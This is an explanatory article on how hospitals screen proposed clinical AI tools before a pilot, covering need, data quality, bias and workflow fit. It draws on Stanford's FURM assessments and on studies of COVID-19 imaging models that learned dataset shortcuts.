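# Screening proposed clinical AI projects before a pilot: clinical need, data quality, bias and workflow fit

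## What a review before the pilot decides, and the measures it uses

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, to look for disease on scans and to draft clinical notes. In a pre-pilot review, a hospital decides whether to advance a proposal for such a tool, send it back for changes or reject it, before the tool affects any patient. A proposal that advances moves towards a pilot, the first limited use in which staff see the tool's output and may act on it. Some hospitals first run a silent trial, in which the tool works on live data but the staff treating the patients cannot see its output.

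Reviewers judge a use case, which is narrower than a product. It specifies the tool, the patients, the decision the tool informs and the staff who make that decision. Using software to move suspicious chest X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list is one use case. Using the same software to read X-rays at night, when no radiologist is available until morning, is another, and a hospital could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second.

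Proposals come from clinicians who want help with a problem on their ward, from researchers who have built a model on the hospital's own records, and from vendors. *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) reports that a committee at UC Davis Health in California reviewed 20 models in roughly its first two years. Some came from Epic, which supplies the electronic health record, some from in-house teams and some from other vendors. What a proposal lacks tends to depend on who makes it. A clinician may know the need well but have no data, and a vendor may have many test results, but only from other hospitals.

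The UC Davis committee approved 14 of the 20, some on condition that a pilot succeeded. It stopped evaluating one because the people whose support the project needed did not all back it, and it withdrew another over questions about the fairness of its features. Other hospitals use slightly different verdicts. A sponsored article that the American Hospital Association (2026) published for hospital trustees describes a committee that can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral. The committee at CommonSpirit Health, a 150-hospital system, has turned down 17 proposed use cases, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026).

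### What the other checks leave open

A proposal often arrives with approvals already attached, but these do not replace a review. The most impressive is usually clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the number of AI-based devices the FDA has authorised at about 1,600. Nearly all take a route called 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of the 691 devices it examined had come that way. A 510(k) applicant has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, but does not have to run a prospective trial showing that patients do better.

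Few manufacturers seem to run such trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials linked to every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials had a main endpoint that patients would feel, such as death, serious illness or loss of function. In 28 of the 34, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. The search relied on trial links in the FDA's own summaries and on automated literature searches, so it probably missed some studies, and a missing trial does not prove that a device fails. George Siontis and colleagues, whose work RAPS (2025) reported, found that 505 of 903 devices had some clinical performance study at clearance. The two counts are compatible, because a performance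 study can show that software reads a scan correctly without showing that anyone's health improved.

Some tools do not need FDA review because a 2016 law removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which software is excluded. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software is probably outside device regulation if it works from ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and shows its reasoning well enough for a clinician to evaluate it. Software that interprets images or issues time-critical directives is likely to be regulated. How to regulate models that academic hospitals build for themselves is disputed. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for them, according to RAPS's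 *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. In August, the FDA (2026) was still collecting opinions on how to assess the risk of generative AI devices and what to require before they are marketed.

FDA clearance is useful evidence about a product, but a product may lack it only because the law did not require it. Williams and colleagues list clearance under "evidence", along with peer-reviewed studies and any real-world results that support or contradict what the manufacturer told the FDA.

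Research ethics review instead exists to protect people who take part in research. For projects still using old, de-identified records, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* lists what an ethics board checks: that the de-identification is adequate, that the data are secure, that there is a plan for incidental findings such as an unnoticed tumour, and that someone has documented where the dataset came from. Much AI work also falls outside the US regulatory definition of human subjects research. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes how a board can therefore meet its legal duties without examining whether a model is valid, fair or likely to work elsewhere. At one hospital, described in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, the ethics committee classified a language-model tool as a practice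 study, which allowed live use without a trial protocol, and medical leadership separately decided to deploy it.

An IT security review checks who can access the data. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance issued in 2025 by the Joint Commission, a US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), treats data security as a separate duty. It calls for encryption, access controls, an incident plan and contract terms on what a vendor may do with exported records. A tool can meet all of these requirements and still be wrong about patients. The same guidance warns that even FDA-approved software can disrupt established workflows and lead to errors.

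Monitoring begins after launch. Patient populations change, vendors update their software, and performance can drift, so hospitals need metrics, incident reports and periodic re-evaluation. The trustees' article from the American Hospital Association sets re-evaluation at once a year and after major upgrades. Monitoring cannot replace the decision made before the pilot, because its evidence comes from patients whose care the tool already affects. Before approving anything, the UC Davis committee asks how and when the sponsor will measure the tool's effect, and whether anyone will be able to distinguish it from the effects of other changes made at the same time. That comparison is hard to reconstruct later if nobody plans for it before launch.

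The Joint Commission now also offers a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI. It covers the hospital's governance and safeguards but does not validate individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

In *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI, a US non-profit), leaders from ten health care organisations concluded that in practice the health system is accountable for validation, not the vendor or the regulator. They recommend setting explicit go/no-go thresholds before a tool goes live, including the minimum benefit and maximum risk of harm the hospital would accept.

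### The four questions

What the hospital has to establish comes down to four questions.

- **Need.** Is there a real clinical problem, and would the output help someone do something about it? The frameworks compared in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* advise studying current care first, before anyone argues for AI.
- **Data.** Do the data behind the tool measure what they are supposed to measure, in patients similar enough to the ones it will meet?
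- **Bias.** Does the tool work worse for some groups of patients, and could its use leave them with worse care? At UC Davis the committee wants this checked in vulnerable subgroups.
- **Workflow.** Who sees the output, at what moment, and what do they stop doing in order to respond to it?

A tool helps a patient only if all four answers hold at once, so it would be a mistake to score each question and add up the points. If nurses already spot a complication an hour before an accurate model predicts it, better data will not make the model useful. If developers trained a model on a misleading record of who was ill, a well-designed workflow will only deliver wrong answers faster, even where the need is urgent. The scoping review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* reaches much the same view. It calls model performance necessary but insufficient, and would also require testing in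 similar settings, a clear clinical action tied to the output, and a workflow that can absorb the tool without new safety burdens.

At UC Davis, a proposal has to satisfy the review committee on purpose, organisational support and feasibility before the committee considers safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence. The model that lacked stakeholder support did not get past the first set of questions, however accurate it might have been.

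This leaves some flexibility. How accurate a tool must be depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm that takes a nurse one glance to check is easier to accept than one that sends a patient for a biopsy, so the UC Davis committee asks whether a model is "acceptably accurate relative to the degree of risk". If a weak answer can be fixed, the proposal goes back for changes, because strengths elsewhere do not make up for it.

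### The measures

Most of the evidence in a proposal concerns a prediction model, which takes information about a patient and returns a risk or a category. Developers train the model on past cases, each of which has a label. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict and that testers later score it against, such as a diagnosis code, a laboratory result or a death within 30 days. What someone wrote down or measured may differ from what was true of the patient.

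A generative model produces new text or images, such as a summary of a patient's chart. A summary often has no single correct answer, so testers have to compare it with the source and count what the model invented, dropped or garbled. Rob Allen, the chief executive of Intermountain Health, described one such error at a meeting that the American Hospital Association wrote up. A nurse had noted that housekeeping had turned over a room, and the tool wrote that the care team had "cleaned the patient", an error that the measures below would not have caught.

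A prediction model flags a patient when the predicted risk is above a threshold that someone must choose. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Lowering the threshold catches more patients with the condition but also causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

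Vendors often lead with the AUC (area under the curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 should have the outcome. If a software fault halved every predicted risk, the AUC would not change, but a hospital using a 20% threshold would no longer flag patients whose risk was originally predicted to be between 20% and 40%.

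Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It is the measure closest to what staff experience, because a nurse who answers an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, PPV depends directly on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the patients the tool examines.

### Why a vendor's accuracy figure does not carry over

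A hospital runs a hypothetical tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom (5%) have the condition. The tool flags 40 of those 50 and wrongly flags 95 (10%) of the other 950. Staff receive 135 alarms, of which 40 are real, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 30%.

If the same tool is used in a clinic where 1% of patients have the condition, 10 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and the tool flags eight of them. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 who are well, so the PPV drops to about 7.5%.

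| Per 1,000 patients | 5% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 10 |
| True alarms | 40 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| PPV | about 30% | about 7.5% |
| Patients sorted correctly | 89.5% | 89.9% |

The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The tool is the same in both places. Clinic staff answer 107 alarms and hospital staff answer 135, but clinic staff answer about 13 for each real case, compared with three or four in the hospital. The last row of the table shows why a vendor's "accuracy" figure can mislead. If accuracy means the share of all patients the tool sorts correctly, it is slightly higher in the clinic, even though the alarms there are far less useful. A tool that flagged nobody in the clinic would be 99% accurate by that measure.

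The clinic could raise the threshold, which might, for example, increase specificity to 98% and reduce sensitivity to 50%. The tool would then give about 20 false alarms and five true ones, for a PPV of 20%, and miss half of the ill patients. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed case does and how much time the staff have, and the vendor cannot answer either question for the clinic.

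The example is also optimistic, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice they can change too, for instance if the vendor tested the tool on severe, obvious cases and the clinic sees mild, early ones. Siontis and colleagues warn that a device validated in one country or region may not perform equally well where the patients differ. Often the hospital cannot tell how much its patients differ from the test population. In the analysis of 691 cleared devices, public summaries for only 31 gave that population's demographic make-up.

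A reviewer can first ask for the tool's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital would use, calculate by hand how many alarms that would produce at the hospital's own prevalence, and show the result to the people who would have to answer them. The second part is local validation, which tests the tool on the hospital's own patients and data. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise asking vendors during procurement whether they are willing to validate or tune the tool on a sample representative of the site where it will run.

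Each of the cases below tests one part of the review and has enough of a public record to show what that part caught or missed. The cases include both successes and failures. Because they are well-documented cases rather than a random sample, they cannot show how often clinical AI goes wrong.

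## Stanford Health Care: is the clinical need real, and can staff act on the output?

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in Palo Alto, California, reviews proposed AI tools with a process called FURM (Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models). Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues described the process and its first six proposals in *Standing on FURM ground* (2024), and published one full set of reports with the confidential figures removed. Those reports follow a proposed model for detecting peripheral arterial disease (PAD), a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, from the statement of need to the plan for a trial.

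Anyone who wants a tool proposes it to the hospital's Data Science team. After an intake interview, a coordinator divides the assessment work among clinicians, data scientists, financial analysts and ethicists. Stage 1 covers what the tool is for and whether it would be worth having. Stage 2 covers how the hospital would run it, and Stage 3 covers how the hospital would measure its effect. A committee of hospital and medical school leaders meets monthly to read the reports and recommend which proposals should continue. Stage 1 requires only a definition of what a model would predict, so the team can reject an idea before anyone has paid to build the model.

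### Stating the need

Stage 1 starts with the problem, because the simulation, the financial projection and the ethics review all depend on how the team defines it. The PAD report states the need in one sentence, as a "way to diagnose PAD earlier in a primary care population" in order to treat more people in time to prevent poor outcomes.

The statement does not mention AI, which leaves room to ask whether something simpler would do. Michael Pfeffer, Stanford's chief information and digital officer, made the general point in Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford’s push to democratize AI* that "a lot of the stuff doesn't need to be solved with AI." Clinics already have a test for PAD, the ankle-brachial index (ABI), which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm, and perhaps they could just order it more often. FURM assessors are supposed to look into existing alternatives like this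 one, although the published PAD report has no heading for them.

There is a good case that doctors miss PAD. About half of patients have no symptoms, according to APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)*, and the Stanford team noted that some people learn they have it only when they may need an amputation. The case for screening is weaker. The ethics reviewers could not tell how common undiagnosed PAD was among the patients the model would screen. According to a note in the trial plan, guidelines also offer little evidence for antiplatelets, one of the usual drug treatments, in people without symptoms. Finding more disease early would help only if early treatment helps those people, which was still partly an assumption at Stage 1.

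The assessors then draw a workflow diagram that shows each point where the model's output would lead someone to act. For PAD, they interviewed practitioners and drew two diagrams. In one, an alert appears in the patient's record during a clinic visit, and the doctor either ignores it or orders an ABI test. In the other, a central team of nurses reviews the day's predictions and refers patients directly to a specialist. Both workflows end at the same specialist, who can see a limited number of patients a day.

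### Simulating the work

The team uses APLUS, an open-source simulation program, to estimate how much good a workflow would do. The program sends patients whose true diagnosis and model score are already known through the diagram. At each branch, a patient's path depends on the score, on a probability (such as the chance that a doctor reads the alert) or on whether a slot is free. Each patient ends up untreated, on medication or in surgery, and the value of that outcome depends on whether the patient really had PAD.

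For the PAD run, the team drew on 4,452 patients and simulated 500 days, averaging 35 visits each. It tested three models that Ghanzouri, Amal and colleagues had built from health records (*Performance and usability testing of an automated tool*, 2022). The best, a deep learning model, had an AUC of 0.96, and the weakest had one of 0.81. The team reported each result on a scale where 0% means treating nobody and 100% is what the same model would achieve with unlimited staff.

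When the specialist could see two patients a day, adding nurses brought no further benefit once they could follow up about three patients a day, and the differences between the models became negligible. In the workflow that relied on doctors, the best model did better than flagging everybody only when doctors read more than 40% of the alerts. Below that, too few referrals reached the specialist to fill the day, so it mattered less which patients were referred.

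Stanford researchers had found a similar pattern a few years earlier. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model that predicts death within 12 months. It was meant to prompt advance care planning, a conversation about what treatment a seriously ill patient would want. If staff could hold only one such conversation a day, the hospital got just under half the benefit it would get with unlimited staff. At five a day, it got nearly all of that benefit.

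Delays also reduced the benefit, because patients could go home before the conversation took place. When a conversation took two days to arrange and complete, the benefit fell to about 75% of the best case, and at four days it fell to 62.5%. With a limit of three conversations a day, two days for each, and one suitable patient in ten declining, the benefit was about 66% of the best case. Without any change to the model, an outpatient service that reached half of the patients the ward had missed raised this to 76%. Such a service always helped more than adding one more daily conversation on the ward.

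### A hundred flags and forty appointments

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients a week and flags 100, of whom 30 are ill, and the clinic has 40 appointments.

If the clinic fills its slots at random from the flagged list, it will see 12 ill patients in an average week (30% of 40) and miss the other 18. If it fills them in order of risk, the result depends on how well the model ranks the flagged patients. A perfect ranking would put all 30 ill patients in the top 40, and a more realistic one might put 22 there. Sorting the existing list by risk could therefore nearly double the number of ill patients the clinic sees.

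Now suppose that everyone the clinic confirms as ill needs a specialist, who can treat 10 new patients a week. The clinic refers 12 people with random selection, 22 with the realistic ranking and 30 with the perfect one, but the specialist treats 10 in every case. A better model might help to choose the sickest 10, but it can't increase the number treated. Improving the ranking also doesn't help if the clinic picks at random from the flagged list.

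Counting ill patients ignores the cost of seeing well ones. Net benefit includes both:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients screened and p is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which acting seems worthwhile. As *Preparing for the bedside* explains, the first term is the expected benefit and the second is the expected harm, weighted by p. The weight is a value judgement written as a number. A clinic that sets p at 10% would accept nine needless appointments to find one ill patient, so each needless appointment counts as one ninth of a case found. At that threshold, the example comes out like this:

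| Who gets an appointment | Ill patients seen | Well patients seen | Net benefit per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 flagged patients (no limit) | 30 | 70 | 22.2 |
| 40 chosen at random | 12 | 28 | 8.9 |
| 40 highest scores, realistic ranking | 22 | 18 | 20.0 |
| 40 highest scores, perfect ranking | 30 | 10 | 28.9 |

With the realistic ranking, the clinic keeps 90% of the net benefit it would get with unlimited capacity, while using 40% of the appointments. These figures hold only if an appointment is enough to help an ill patient, which stops being true once the specialist's list is full.

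In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) call the net benefit that remains after such limits the "realized net benefit" and derive formulas for it. One of their examples is a model for intensive care admission in a hospital with three free beds. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false alarm then does more harm.

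Net benefit also lets a reviewer compare a model with treating everyone or no one, which the AUC cannot do. In *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome*, a study of a complication of aneurysm repair, the model had a net benefit of 6.7 per 100 patients at a 20% threshold, compared with −4.0 for treating everyone. Many proposals will lack this number. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for cardiac surgery, studies in that field still rarely report it.

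### Money and values

The financial projection compares the proposed workflow with current practice. It includes the costs of building or buying the tool, maintaining it, staffing the work, and providing any care that follows. For PAD, the analysts projected finances for the launch year and the next five years, and expected the screening to pay for itself.

Much of the revenue would come from cardiovascular procedures on newly diagnosed patients, but a large share of the margin would come from ABI tests on people the model flagged who did not have PAD. The analysts warned that insurers might object. Projected profit also rose when the model flagged more patients, so a hospital that looked only at this part of the assessment would have a financial reason to set the threshold too low.

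In the ethics review, the team looks for what it calls value collisions, where groups with a stake in the tool want different things from it. Interviewers cover seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm and patient autonomy. They ask who is responsible for the model's performance, whether staff can switch it off, and what patients should be told about it. One aim of the PAD project was to reduce missed diagnoses among patients who are not white men. The reviewers pointed out that most of the people the tool would screen were white, and asked the designers to work out whether it would reach enough other patients to detect a benefit or a harm. They also expected people to use the risk score for unplanned purposes once it was in the chart.

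For this early review, the reviewers interviewed only the people leading the PAD project, which they recorded as a weakness. HEAL-AI, the Stanford lab that runs the ethics reviews, now interviews eight to ten people per tool, including developers, the staff who would use it, and patients, according to its page *Our Process*. A standing panel of trained patient volunteers and a group of ethics experts from outside the project then read the draft, and the lab aims to finish within 30 days. Patients' views have affected decisions about alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws, according to Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*.

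The PAD proposal passed Stage 1, and the next step was to find clinicians with time to do the work. In Stage 2, the team compared expected patient numbers with capacity at each step and named a clinical champion, a budget holder and someone responsible for the IT. It also planned to train a random forest, although a deep learning model had done best in the simulation, and did not explain the change.

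Stage 3 produces a monitoring plan and a prospective evaluation, starting with a silent trial. For PAD, the team then planned to randomly assign patients to outreach or usual care and compare how many in each group were diagnosed. Amputations, heart attacks and strokes were only secondary or longer-term measures, so the trial could succeed on its main endpoint without showing that patients' health had improved.

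### The six proposals

All six went through Stage 1, with these results:

| Proposal | Patients affected per year | Financial finding | Ethical concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for PAD | about 1,400 | Pays for itself | Meant to help under-diagnosed groups, but most patients screened would be white | Advanced |
| Documentation and coding for inpatient care | about 35,000 | Pays for itself | Higher billing could raise what patients pay | Advanced |
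| Estimating coronary artery calcium from CT scans | about 5,800 | Pays for itself | Unclear who would act on the scores; mostly white population | Not among the two that advanced |
| Avoiding unplanned emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | Needs external support | Could favour patients who already tend to seek care | Did not advance |
| Screening for severe heart attack (STEMI) in the emergency department | about 150 | Needs external support | Other patients might have less access to an ECG | Did not advance |
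| Identifying hospital-acquired sepsis | about 2,700 | Needs external support | No testing in a clinical setting; unclear what safety testing would mean | Did not advance |

According to Callahan and colleagues, the committee seemed to favour projects with many patients likely to benefit, a sustainable budget, and ethical problems that the hospital could monitor or fix by changing the workflow. PAD screening and the documentation tool both fitted that description. The documentation tool would affect far more patients than any other proposal, but the main ethical worry was that those patients might get larger bills.

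The heart-attack proposal failed because it would affect only about 150 patients a year, which made the cost of implementing it high per patient. The oncology proposal needed full-time nurses to contact patients at risk, and it covered only breast cancer, lung cancer and lymphoma, which account for a small share of the cancer patients Stanford treats. The team said its conclusion would change if the project covered other cancers.

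The sepsis proposal would reach nearly twice as many patients as PAD screening, but its problem was the model's errors. Based on the performance data then available, the costs of the cases it missed, such as longer hospital stays, were extreme compared with the gains from those it caught. The project would have needed outside money to cover the difference.

Little is public about the coronary calcium proposal. Calcium in the heart's arteries is a sign of heart disease, and a model that measures it on a scan could identify people who might benefit from a statin. The proposal had sound projected finances and the second-largest number of patients of the six, but only two others moved to implementation, and the team didn't explain why this one did not. The listed concern about who would manage the scores may have contributed, but that is a guess. Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care*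 (2024) later mentioned a chest-scan model of this kind among the tools Stanford had assessed, but did not specify whether it was in use.

### How far to trust the method

Six proposals at one wealthy academic centre are too few to show that FURM picks the right tools. A better test would compare the simulated benefit with what happened after launch, but the 2024 paper doesn't make that comparison. The paper does show that FURM can stop proposals, including ones with a plausible clinical purpose, and that the team can explain most of its refusals.

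The assessments also take a lot of staff time. The team could complete one a month, counting each stage separately, and hoped to bring three to five projects a year to deployment. If one proposal in three continues to pass, each success requires three Stage 1 assessments, one Stage 2 and one Stage 3. That is five months of the team's capacity, which allows two or three projects a year, slightly below the target. Stanford argues that skipping the assessments costs more. The team cites an estimate of over $200,000 to integrate a single model into a workflow, and Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist, warns of "pilotitis", in which a hospital runs one pilot after another and none leads to deployment.

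Some of the simulation's inputs are partly guesses. For PAD, the team assumed that doctors ignore alerts at random, that nurses never tire of them and that the specialist always chooses the right treatment. The values assigned to each outcome matter even more. On a scale where 1 is a healthy life, the team rated moderate PAD at 0.85 without treatment and 0.90 with medication, and a healthy person on needless medication at 0.95. Medication therefore raises an ill person's score by 0.05 and lowers a well person's by the same amount, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of PAD is above 50%. If needless medication lowered the score by just 0.01, the break-even point would drop to about 17%, and far more patients would qualify.

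Jung and colleagues acknowledge that outcome values can be very hard to estimate. They used health spending after discharge as a stand-in, although the real aim of advance care planning is care that matches a patient's wishes. To account for the uncertainty, they reported results as fractions of the best case and varied the inputs by 10% either way, which is useful but covers only small errors. This kind of simulation is probably better at finding the bottleneck than at predicting the size of the benefit. Even with quite large errors in the outcome values, it would still show that a specialist's two daily slots limit everything upstream.

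*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, an outside paper on language models in public health, argues that FURM's go/no-go decision lacks a specific test of model performance. This criticism seems fair. Stage 2 includes an evaluation protocol but no standard pass mark, and the PAD proposal advanced from Stage 1 even though the ethics reviewers found that nobody had safety-tested the model or defined what a safety test for it would be.

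The hardest problem is that the financial criteria count against tools that serve few patients. A fixed cost of $200,000 comes to about $6 per patient for the documentation tool in its first year and over $1,300 for the heart-attack tool. Yet catching a heart attack in time may be worth more to a patient than many better-coded records. Tools for rare diseases or small minority groups will tend to have the same problem, however well they work.

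Stanford replies that a project can go ahead without paying for itself. The projection identifies the extra cost so that someone can budget for it, and when the team advises against a proposal, it discusses what changes might reverse the advice. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, also described a category of "soft value" in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). For instance, Stanford pays for AI scribes because they help doctors give patients better attention, not because they let doctors see more patients. These answers are reasonable, but in the first six cases, all three proposals that needed external support stopped. A hospital that copies the method could protect small groups by recording the clinical verdict separately from the financial one, so that its leaders can see when they are refusing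 a useful tool because of its price.

### What has changed since the first six

Stanford now decides first whether a tool needs the full assessment. Shah told Becker's Hospital Review (*Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*) that Stanford makes this decision through a process called the Responsible AI Life Cycle, and that software to transcribe a Zoom meeting, for example, would not need the full assessment. But Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* tells patients that the governance group uses FURM to assess any new AI tool before the hospital adopts it.

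The team did only the ethics part of the method when Stanford wanted to pilot generative AI for drafting replies to patient messages. They judged that the project didn't need a usefulness estimate or a financial projection.

The original simulations treated all patients as equally able to follow up. But a model that is equally accurate for everyone could still mostly help patients who can take time off work to come in. To address this, the ethics team is also using a $1 million research award to develop a program called FairFlow. Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process* describes the program, which simulates what happens when some groups find it harder than others to come in for the care a model recommends.

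Researchers elsewhere also plan to use APLUS. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study of a connective tissue disorder, sets out a plan to run it before committing significant resources to putting the study's algorithm into practice.

The number of tools Stanford has reviewed by now is unclear. The 2024 paper counted six, and neither Sharp's January 2026 account nor Stanford's descriptions of the process give a later total. Shah said the advance care planning model, which went into use, had led to better care for about 6,700 patients over two to three years. He did not say how Stanford had measured the improvement.

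## COVID-19 imaging models: are the data fit for purpose?

The clinical need was clear in 2020. Laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce in many places, and chest scans sometimes showed signs of the disease in patients who had tested negative. Researchers wrote hundreds of papers about models to read those scans automatically. They built the models quickly from whatever images they could find, and many of the models' problems came from those images.

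Roberts and colleagues, in a systematic review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2021), searched for every paper and preprint on COVID-19 imaging models from January to early October 2020. They found 2,212. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 320, of which 62 passed a quality screen. They judged none of the 62 to be of potential clinical use.

The screen that cut the number of papers from 320 to 62 mainly checked whether a paper described its method well enough for someone else to repeat it. Of the 215 deep learning papers that failed, 61% did not properly explain how the authors chose their final model, and 58% did not explain how they prepared the images. A paper could therefore fail even if its model was good, and some of the papers that failed had appeared in leading journals.

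The reviewers used PROBAST, a checklist for risk of bias, to assess the 62 papers that passed. Bias here means a systematic difference between a model's reported performance and its true performance. Fifty-five papers had a high risk of bias in at least one of four areas, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one.

### What was wrong with the images

Many public collections let anyone upload images, and developers merged these collections into what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one merged dataset did not realise that one of its components contained another. When an image appears twice, one copy can end up in the training data and the other in the test data, so the test partly measures memorisation. Suppose a model classifies 80% of new images correctly, and all of the images it has already seen. If a quarter of the test set consists of copies,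 the developers will report 85% accuracy. One team claimed an external validation on a dataset that included both of the collections they had trained on.

Sixteen of the 62 papers took their comparison images from a popular collection of pneumonia X-rays in which every patient was between one and five years old. A model can separate these images well from X-rays of adults with COVID-19 just by telling children from adults, and the papers commonly didn't mention the children's ages. The collections also differed in other ways. Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the images and could still identify which of two collections an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92.

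Developers who used public collections could not check whether an image labelled "COVID-19" came from someone who had the disease, and the reviewers rated the labels as unclear in 30 of the 35 papers that used such data. Private data had better labels, with 24 of 33 papers using a PCR (the standard laboratory test) or antibody result. In some of the others, people had assigned the labels by looking at the same images the model would be given. PCR also has limits, since a negative result does not rule out COVID-19 and few papers recorded the time between the test and the scan. A model scored against PCR cannot appear better than PCR, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake.

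Most developers did not find out how their models would perform elsewhere. Forty-eight of the 62 papers tested only on data from the same source as the training data, and only 12 used a truly separate test set. Some reported results still looked excellent, with AUCs from 0.70 to 1.00 for deep learning models that read CT scans.

### High scores without the disease

This kind of failure was known before the pandemic. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each version on images not used to train it. The table gives the AUCs.

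| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On X-rays from either hospital alone, the model did about as well as a model trained only at that hospital. The improvement to 0.931, the figure a vendor would naturally quote, came from comparing X-rays across the two hospitals. In this dataset, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so knowing where an image came from helped a great deal. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. For a two-way rule like this, the AUC is the average of the share of pneumonia X-rays in the test that came from Mount Sinai (about 92%) and the share of the others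 that came from NIH (about 80%).

The network could easily learn such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained it to identify the hospital, it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital from most regions of an NIH image without it.

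They then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With a prevalence of 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data there included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Even so, the model trained on both hospitals did poorly there as a screening tool. At a threshold that caught 38 of the 39 cases, it also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia.

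A hospital that trains a model only on its own patients can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, the network could always distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of scanner predicted the diagnosis.

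*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year, tested whether COVID-19 models relied on shortcuts. As was usual for such models, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee combined positive and negative X-rays from different sources, with 408 positives from journal figures and websites and over 112,000 negatives from NIH. Any difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The model's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same collections but 0.76 on images from Spain. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the model lost about half its advantage over chance. The researchers expected a smaller drop when they trained on the Spanish images, because the positive and negative cases came from the same region, but the AUC fell even further, from 0.995 to 0.70.

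The researchers looked for the shortcuts responsible, meaning features that predict the label for reasons unrelated to the disease. Heat maps of the areas that most affected the predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the left-right markers. In one experiment, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, which raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 in the negative image from about one in a million to about 50%. Only a handful of 1,000 random swaps of the same size had as large an effect.

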